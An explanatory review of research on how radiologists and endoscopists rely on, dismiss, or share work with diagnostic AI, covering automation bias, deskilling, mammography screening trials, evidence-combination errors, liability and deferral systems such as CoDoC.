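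Judging first does not solve the problem, though. Baltay's students all judged before they saw the AI's answer. By the original labels, seeing it then led them to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right ones to wrong ones. By the panel's labels, counting only the clear X-rays, they corrected 61 wrong answers and changed 40 right ones to wrong ones. No group saw the AI's answer straight away, so we can't tell from the study how much judging first protected them. American radiologists also judged first when they used the early mammogram software, and their specificity still fell.

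Reading every scan in full before looking at the AI's output also conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying AI, because it saves the radiologist no reading time. The remedy is therefore less suited to hospitals that want to cut work than to those that want to find more disease.

A second proposal, which Dratsch supports in the RSNA release, is to show how confident the AI is. This helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which was not true of the mammogram models that Nam and colleagues tested with blank images. People also need to understand the number. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. In the Hungarian study, a confidence of 0% meant that the AI was undecided between two answers, but a student could easily have read it as "certainly wrong", though the researchers did not test how students understood it.

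The AI's marks in the Taib study included suspicion scores, but readers still missed more of the cancers it had failed to flag. The scores could hardly have helped with those cancers, because the software displayed nothing for areas that scored below 10 out of 100.

Many developers add explanations to AI output, most often a heat map. The Dratsch experiment and the Hungarian study both included heat maps, and participants still accepted wrong answers. Heat maps are therefore not enough, but neither study had a comparison group without them, so we can't tell whether they help a little. Explanations may also do harm. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

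According to the research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. People with little time will check an answer if that takes much less effort than working it out. During a colonoscopy, a doctor may spend ten minutes searching the bowel for growths, but if software draws a box around a possible growth, the doctor can quickly check that spot.

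A heat map on a mammogram saves much less work. It shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist must still decide whether that area is cancerous, which may be the hard part. Checking is harder still when the AI marks nothing, because the radiologist would have to search the whole image, which is the original task. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with errors of omission. Sánchez makes a similar argument about the effort of checking, but presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly in clinicians.

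Warning people about AI's mistakes may not be enough either. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every physician had taken it.

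Taib's team suggests changing the software instead. If readers dismiss false alarms more easily than they find unflagged cancers, developers should lower the threshold so that the AI misses fewer cancers. This is plausible for experienced screening readers, but the aneurysm study suggests that false alarms would mislead beginners. More marks also take more time, as the British readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

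### Does working with AI erode skill?

All these remedies rely on the clinician's ability to spot the problem unaided. Regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

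Clinicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. One possible factor is workload, since busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The study's counts imply that the same doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier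 period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern, since centres with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next even if nothing changes. A group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

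The harm to patients is also unclear. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy both before and after the change, and they found six cancers before it and eight after. If they became less watchful, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. A change in attention is more plausible, perhaps because the doctors had grown used to waiting for the software's signal.

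A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports that interpretation. The researchers recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
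|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided performance, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

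The two studies conflict less than they may seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline limited to those. There is some evidence that doctors search less well on days without AI while they are getting used to having it, but no good evidence yet of a lasting loss of skill. Radiologists could differ from both groups because they read still images instead of steering a camera.

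### Learning with AI from the start

A trainee who always works with AI may never develop the unaided skill that an experienced doctor can fall back on. The Norwegian results are mildly discouraging about AI as a teacher. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, almost none of the gain remained after the software was removed (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They did not get worse either. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction. The seven were also not complete beginners, as each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

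*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Trainees may learn from being shown something they missed, but becoming more confident because they trust the AI teaches them nothing about the image.

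None of these studies followed people who trained with AI from the beginning. The effect on them will be hard to measure because they have no earlier unaided performance to compare with. Hospitals would need to test them without AI and compare their scores with those of trainees who learned without it, who will become harder to find as AI spreads.

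## When do clinicians dismiss AI output that is right?

Clinicians also reject AI output that is right. Researchers call this under-reliance, and it is the opposite of automation bias. It is hard to study because, after a radiologist dismisses an alarm, few patients get the biopsy that could show whether the alarm was right.

### A Swedish trial with three readers

The ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm shows how radiologists respond to an AI's flags in real screening. Two radiologists and Lunit's Insight MMG software each assessed every mammogram without seeing the others' results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could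 see the AI's score and its outline around any suspicious spot.

Recalls based on the AI's flags alone would have found nearly as many cancers as recalls based on the two radiologists' flags (246 compared with 250), and 47% fewer women would have been called back.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) then studied how consensus discussions handled each kind of flag among 54,991 women. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The counts in the last row are calculated from the totals.

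| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |
| All three | about 480 | 395 (82.6%) | 34.2% |

A flag raised by one radiologist alone was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag raised by the AI alone, but the women recalled on the AI's flags were six times as likely to have cancer. The gap was narrower for invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flags and 3.1% of those recalled on a radiologist's. Although fewer of the AI's flags led to recalls, its 1,886 flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses, while the radiologists' 1,858 led to nine.

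The trial can't show whether the reviewers missed many cancers among the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and whom they did not recall, because those women had no biopsies. The 22% certainly doesn't apply to them, since it would imply about 400 more cancers in a trial that found 269. The reviewers presumably recalled the women with the most suspicious scans, so cancer should be far less common among the rest.

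A high share of cancers among the recalled women doesn't prove that the reviewers were too strict either. Suppose the AI's flags were 86 scans with a visible abnormality and 1,800 with nothing to see. Recalling only the 86 would be right, however many of them had cancer. To show that the reviewers were too strict, researchers would need to know the cancer rate among the scans the reviewers only just dismissed. If the reviewers had recalled 14.2% of the scans that only the AI flagged too, they would have called back about 180 more women. If 3.4% of those women had cancer, the rate the reviewers accepted when only a radiologist had flagged the scan, that would have meant about six more cancers.

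When only the AI had flagged a scan, two radiologists had already cleared it, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made the reviewers more likely to dismiss the flag. Signs that two radiologists missed may also be hard for the next two to see, and the researchers accept that this, rather than mistrust of the AI, may explain the dismissals. They planned to follow the women for 23 months to look for cancers that the reviewers had dismissed.

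The reviewers may also have trusted the AI too little when it cleared a scan. Nearly half of all recalls (623 of 1,348) were of women whom the AI had not flagged, and only 18 of them had cancer. But recalling none of these women would have missed those cancers, so this looks more like a choice to accept many false alarms than an error.

### Similar evidence from Germany

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of 15,356 German women, which used the Transpara software from the MASAI trial. The differences between the published totals can be compared with the Swedish figures.

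| | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Sweden, radiologists only | 2,487 | 623 (25.1%) | 18 (2.9%) |
| Germany, AI only | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| Germany, radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 (39.8%) | 13 (3.1%) |

In both countries the reviewers recalled fewer of the women the AI flagged, and more of those they did recall had cancer, although the German difference in cancers could be due to chance. The German reviewers were almost four times as likely as the Swedish ones to act on a flag from the AI alone, but they found cancer in only 1.2% of those cases, compared with 1.0% in Sweden. This suggests that the Swedish reviewers were not dismissing many cancers that a recall would have found, but the evidence is weak because the software, its threshold and the women's ages all differed.

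### What became of the dismissed scans

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had the follow-up data that these trials lacked. Their British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used stored mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, with records of any cancer that appeared over the next 39 months. They replaced the second human reader with Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, the British term for this kind of consensus decision.

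With AI, the process was about as accurate as with two human readers. But the AI had also flagged many cancers that were diagnosed only later, and the arbitrators dismissed most of them. Of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, either between screenings or at the next one, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 before arbitration. Only 31 were still flagged afterwards, so the arbitrators had dismissed three-quarters. With two human readers, 51 such cancers were flagged before arbitration and 21 afterwards, so the arbitrators had dismissed about three-fifths. Mistrust of the AI may explain some of that difference, but these cancers were evidently hard to recognise whether a person or the AI had flagged them.

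Altogether, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it and on 2,307 healthy women. Overruling the AI was therefore right 96% of the time, and recalling all of these women would have added about 25 false alarms for each cancer.

Some of the 93 cases should not count as correct AI output. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. If the arbitrators had recalled these women, doctors might have examined healthy tissue and sent them home. The clearest examples of people rejecting good advice are the 24 cases in which the AI had marked only the cancer.

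### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists weigh an AI's assessment against their own. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

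The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most of the radiologists judged 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations. A group of 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between repeats. Another 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then with it. The last two groups show how the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient changed.

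Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists who had seen the patient's history. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was given only the X-ray, but its AUC of 0.85 was still higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their answers got no closer to the experts' verdict, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

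Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when it gave a middling probability. The second result is surprising, because someone who weighed the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, after seeing more of it. The radiologists must have been combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment incorrectly.

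### Two errors in combining evidence

Odds make it easiest to see what went wrong. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have a certain abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The radiologist sees something on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4, to 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. The AI then gives a result that, taken on its own, would multiply the odds by 8.

If the two readings are independent, the radiologist should multiply the odds by both numbers. The odds become 0.11 × 4 × 8 = 3.56, a probability of 78%.

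But the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray, and may both have reacted to the same shadow. If so, the radiologist has already used some of the AI's evidence. If the AI adds only a factor of 3 to what the radiologist knew, the odds are 0.11 × 4 × 3 = 1.33, and the correct probability is 57%. A radiologist who says 78% has counted the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect.

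The other error is to give the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. To see it separately, suppose that the two readings really are independent, so that 78% is right. Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologist's final answer with this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI)

A radiologist who weighs both correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter. A weight of 0.26 reduces the AI's factor from 8 to 8^0.26, or about 1.7. If we keep d at 1 for simplicity, the final odds are 0.44 × 8^0.26 ≈ 0.76, and the radiologist gives a probability of 43% when the correct one is 78%.

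Under-weighting the AI's advice can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the two readings can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a prominent shadow, of a kind for which the AI usually gives a 90% probability of an abnormality, and the AI gives 40%. That is low for an X-ray with such a shadow, so it should make the radiologist less confident that the abnormality is there. But a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent compares the 40% with the 10% of all patients who have the abnormality, and becomes more confident.

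The researchers estimated that the correct update and the one that ignores overlap pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of judgments. In those cases, seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists further from the experts' verdict, as the theory predicts. A model that included both under-weighting and ignoring overlap also fitted the data much better than one with under-weighting alone.

This is good evidence of the pattern of mistakes but not of their cause. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand, and might have learned to use it better over months of work. The estimates are also averages. The weights varied from person to person, and about 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

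### False alarms

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. Imaging AI can raise many false alarms. In ScreenTrustCAD, one in a hundred of the cases flagged by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis. In the London study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

Warren and colleagues found some signs that false marks made arbitrators trust the AI less. On the 93 cancers where the arbitrators overruled it, the AI had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all the cancers. When asked where the AI was unreliable, 12 of the 21 arbitrators who answered said it flagged too many calcifications. The extra boxes may have distracted the arbitrators from the correct one, but the AI may also have drawn more of them on mammograms that anyone would find difficult.

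Newer software makes fewer false marks. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* reports 3.9 false marks per mammogram for one product, while Google's software drew 0.12 false boxes per healthy woman in London. With fewer false marks, clinicians should find each mark easier to take seriously, although most marks in screening will still be false.

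None of these studies varied the number of false alarms to see how people responded, so they can't separate fatigue from good judgment. People should be somewhat sceptical of a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100, but this becomes fatigue when they also stop looking properly at the one case where it is right.

### Information the AI lacks

A radiologist may also reject an AI's output based on information the AI wasn't given. In the chest X-ray experiment, a cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient had a persistent cough helped to tell them apart. Radiologists benefited from having the clinical history, so this is a legitimate reason to overrule the AI.

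Knowing the patient's history doesn't explain why radiologists gave the AI so little weight. If it did, the answers of radiologists who saw the history should have differed more from the AI's, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference.

Extra information can also mislead clinicians. Google's software did not use a woman's earlier mammograms, and the arbitrators knew this. Among the 93 cancers on which they overruled the AI, 75% had earlier images available, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. When earlier images were available, the arbitrators said these had affected their decision about two-thirds of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest the arbitrators may have seen no change since the last screening and felt reassured. That is usually sensible, but a slow-growing cancer may look much the same as it did three years before.

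### The fear of being sued

A radiologist who overrules an AI and is wrong leaves a record that a lawyer can use. To test how a jury might see this, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed when an AI had found it, and 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. AZmed sells radiology software, but Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the same "AI penalty".

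Telling the jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false lowered the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%.

How a radiologist works with the AI also affects how people judge them. In a later study by the same group, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI alarm about a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

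These results suggest that fear of lawsuits should make radiologists less willing to dismiss an AI's alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Liability therefore doesn't explain well why reviewers dismissed so many of the AI's flags. It better explains why a radiologist might ignore an AI that clears a scan, because half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

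Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of that idea. Radiologists who fear missing something might raise their estimate of the chance of an abnormality when the AI's estimate is higher, but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. The radiologists in the experiment did lower their estimates when the AI rated an abnormality very unlikely, which doesn't fit the idea. But they knew that the cases came from past patients and that nobody could sue them, so the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do at work. The evidence from jurors is limited too, because they read a short description instead of sitting through a trial.

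### Why general advice can't fix both mistakes

A radiologist can rely on an AI too much in some cases and too little in others without any change of attitude. The patient discussed earlier had a probability of 31% before the AI gave a result worth a factor of 8 on its own. The radiologist can't easily tell how much that result overlaps with what they already know. The table shows the right answer for four possibilities, next to the answers of someone who ignores the overlap and always gives the AI the same weight.

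| What the AI's result really adds | Right answer | Answer with a weight of 0.26 | Answer with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 8 | 78% | 43% | 56% |
| Multiplies them by 3 | 57% | 43% | 56% |
| Nothing | 31% | 43% | 56% |
| Halves them | 18% | 43% | 56% |

At a weight of 0.26, the radiologist trusts the AI too little in the top two rows and too much in the bottom two. Advice to trust AI more might raise the weight to 0.5, which would help in the top two rows but do further harm in the bottom two. Advice to trust it less would do the reverse. No single weight is right for all four rows, because the right amount of trust depends on what the AI has detected that the radiologist has not.

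Real readers show the same mixture. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked the marks that an AI or a colleague had left on mammograms. They dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI, but they also accepted 33 of its 42 marks on harmless lumps. They were much better at spotting its mistakes on large, harmless calcifications, correcting 29 of 46. A warning to be more sceptical might have helped with the lumps, but it could also have led them to dismiss more correct flags.

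Trying harder doesn't seem to help much either. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference to the results. They conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

Where people and AI do work on the same scan, advice about particular kinds of output is more promising. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the scans that Transpara put in its top risk category solely because of calcifications with a score below 75 out of 100. A radiologist could be sceptical of those flags and still take the software's other warnings seriously. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and women who were not recalled had no biopsy, so another hospital would need to check this pattern before relying on it.

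## How should cases be divided between clinicians and AI?

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most scans should go to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both, because radiologists were poor at combining the AI's judgment with their own. A hospital that follows this advice needs a rule for deciding which scans go where, and must accept that nobody will be able to catch some of the mistakes.

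### Who can catch whose mistake

Hospitals can share the reading between clinicians and AI in four main ways.

| Arrangement | If the AI misses a disease | If a clinician misses a disease |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises on every scan | The clinician reads every scan and may see it | The AI may mark it, and the clinician may accept the mark |
| The AI is an independent second reader | The human reader may flag it, and arbitrators decide | The AI may flag it, and arbitrators decide |
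| The AI sorts scans by risk | One radiologist still reads a low-risk scan | A second radiologist reads the scan only if the AI rated it high-risk |
| The AI closes some scans alone | Nobody else looks at the scans it closes | Another reader or the AI may catch it on the remaining scans |

When the AI advises on every scan, one person decides after seeing its output and may trust it too much or too little. Using the AI as an independent second reader avoids part of this problem, because the first radiologist judges the scan without seeing the AI's result, but it leads to more disagreement. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated this arrangement on 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary, using Mia, the product also tested in Aberdeen. With the AI as second reader, the share of exams that needed arbitration rose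 from 3.3% to 12.3%.

The arrangement still saves work. Two human readers with occasional arbitration require an average of 2.033 human judgments per exam. One human reader with more frequent arbitration requires 1.123, which is 44.8% fewer. If an arbitration takes four times as long as an ordinary reading, the saving falls to 30.0%.

The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, while the first human reader had flagged only 26. But the simulated process recalled just 27 of the AI's 111, partly because of how the simulation was designed. Where no arbitration had taken place, it used the original second reader's decision, so if the first reader had cleared a scan, the AI's flag could lead to a recall only if the second reader had flagged the scan too. Real arbitrators may not do much better. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators could see the AI's flags and still dismissed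 three-quarters of the cases they reviewed in which cancer was later diagnosed.

Sorting by risk, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, still has at least one radiologist read every exam. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway, whose researchers propose that an AI read every exam first and that radiologists read only the high-risk ones. On past exams, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Norway normally has two radiologists read each exam, so a reduction of more than half means that the AI would close some exams alone, with no radiologist checking for the cancers it missed.

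### The arithmetic of deferral

A deferral rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person. The total number of errors is then:

total errors = AI's errors on the cases it keeps + people's errors on the rest

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, and the AI is confident about 6,000 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| Who reads | Errors on the 6,000 confident scans | Errors on the other 4,000 | Total |
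|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 (0.5%) | 220 (5.5%) | 250 |
| People alone | 140 (2.3%) | 160 (4%) | 300 |
| AI keeps the 6,000, people read the 4,000 | 30 | 160 | 190 |

The AI is better than people overall, but people are better on the scans it finds hard, so sharing beats both.

The gain depends on the AI being more accurate when it is confident. If an AI made the same 250 errors overall but was no more accurate when confident, its 6,000 scans would contain 150 errors. The 4,000 left to people would be an ordinary mix of cases, and people would make 120 errors on them. The total of 270 would be worse than using the AI for everything. To justify deferral, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the AI is wrong when it is confident, as well as its average accuracy.

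Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's error rate on the scans it is confident about rises from 0.5% to 5%. It then makes 300 errors on those 6,000 scans and people still make 160 on the rest, for a total of 460. The hospital would have made far fewer errors with people alone. Dividing the cases stops reducing errors once the AI's error rate on its confident scans reaches 2.3%, the rate at which people get those same scans wrong.

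The radiologists might not notice, because their 4,000 scans look the same as before and all the new errors are in scans they never see. The hip-fracture model shows how this could happen. Some broken hips at Stanford presumably had scores close to zero, since the researchers had to lower the threshold so far to catch them. A deferral rule based on the Adelaide scores could have treated those hips as the most clearly healthy. In Aberdeen the scores rose instead. That would have been expensive but much easier to spot, since the number of women flagged would have jumped.

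The 4% error rate for people could change too. Disease would be more common among the scans they still read, which may keep them alert, but reading only difficult scans all day may tire them.

### A system that learns when to defer

The best-known attempt to learn such a rule for medical images is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google and DeepMind, described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and a later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

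CoDoC uses the score an existing AI gives a scan to decide whether to accept that AI's verdict or send the scan to clinicians, who read it without AI. Because CoDoC needs only the score and not the scan, a hospital can add it to a commercial product without changing the product. To fit CoDoC's decision rule, the hospital needs a set of past cases that record the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease.

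At any score, deferring changes the outcome only if the clinicians would disagree with the AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, suppose that the AI clears everyone who scores between 0.3 and 0.4, but clinicians would flag six of those with cancer and 20 of those without. Deferring everyone in that range to the clinicians would raise sensitivity by 10 percentage points (six of 60) and lower specificity by 0.2 points (20 of 9,940). CoDoC makes this comparison across all scores, with a setting for how heavily to weight sensitivity relative to specificity, and defers wherever the clinicians do better on that weighting.

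A small set of past cases may contain only one or two cancers near any given score, so CoDoC smooths the data by also using cases with nearby scores. The smoothing helped when the set was small, but with large sets a simple search for the best cut-offs did about equally well.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

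| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The AI alone was worse than double reading on both measures, but the combination was at least as good as double reading with a third of the work. The paper's figure of 25% fewer false alarms seems slightly high, since the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The results also come from replaying decisions that radiologists made between 2012 and 2015, so, as with the GEMINI simulation, people might behave differently in practice.

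The tuberculosis results are less encouraging but probably more useful to a hospital deciding whether to try deferral. The researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial products on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. With three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, while radiologists read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. It didn't help with the two most accurate products.

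To find out why, the researchers gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it directly to the test cases, and they allowed it to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, whatever score those two products gave, handing the X-ray to a radiologist would hardly have improved the result. Radiologists may still have been right about some X-rays that the software got wrong, but the scores couldn't be used to identify them.

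Dvijotham and colleagues also tested their mammography AI at an American screening centre, where it did clearly worse on its own. After they refitted the deferral rule to local cases, the combination had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the radiologists', with roughly half the readings. They report improvements with as few as 40 local cases. This is encouraging for a hospital that knows its patients or machines are different, but refitting wouldn't have helped Aberdeen on the day an upgrade changed the scores, because nobody would have known it was needed.

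### What came after CoDoC

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a review from November 2026, still uses CoDoC as an example of how to delegate between AI and clinicians. Since CoDoC, researchers have mostly looked for better delegation rules. The system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) can let the AI decide, send the X-ray to a radiologist, or, as an added third option, send the radiologist both the X-ray and the AI's output.

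They tested it on a public collection of 324 chest X-rays, apparently from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, that includes radiologists' readings with and without AI.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Deferral with two options | 92.0% |
| Deferral with three options | 97.5% |

The version with three options sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. Its whole gain seems to have come from the option of sending cases to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that few cases should be handled that way. Sun and colleagues suspect that 324 X-rays were too few for the two-option version to learn from. That can't be the full explanation, because the three-option version had to learn more from the same X-rays.

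The best version did equally well when its only input was the name of the abnormality. It had no information about the X-ray, so it could not have been telling easy X-rays from hard ones. It must have learned something closer to a fixed list that assigns some abnormalities to the AI and others to radiologists. If that result holds up, hospitals might get much of the benefit from a simple policy that staff can read and check, and that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence in each case. The evidence is thin for now, because the researchers merged the radiologists' answers into a single imaginary reader, and in two larger collections they had to simulate the readings made with AI.

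Deferral is also used in eye screening. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) describes software that looks for swelling of the retina in people with diabetes and marks uncertain scans for a specialist. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90% in a real screening programme.

Someone has to be available to read the deferred cases. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for the safe use of radiology AI, warns that deferral reduces risk without removing it and can delay care. Deferral caused delays in the Thai eye clinics, where each rejected photograph meant another trip for the patient. *RAISE* recommends calibrating the threshold at each site and using software to automatically assign every deferred case to a suitable radiologist.

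### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists working with AI often underperform because they rely on it too much or too little. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, quoted by Radiology Business in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that giving clinicians and AI separate responsibilities avoids both errors.

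RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide the work. In the first, the AI starts, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, expects hospitals to switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre might let AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors go first when they are teaching.

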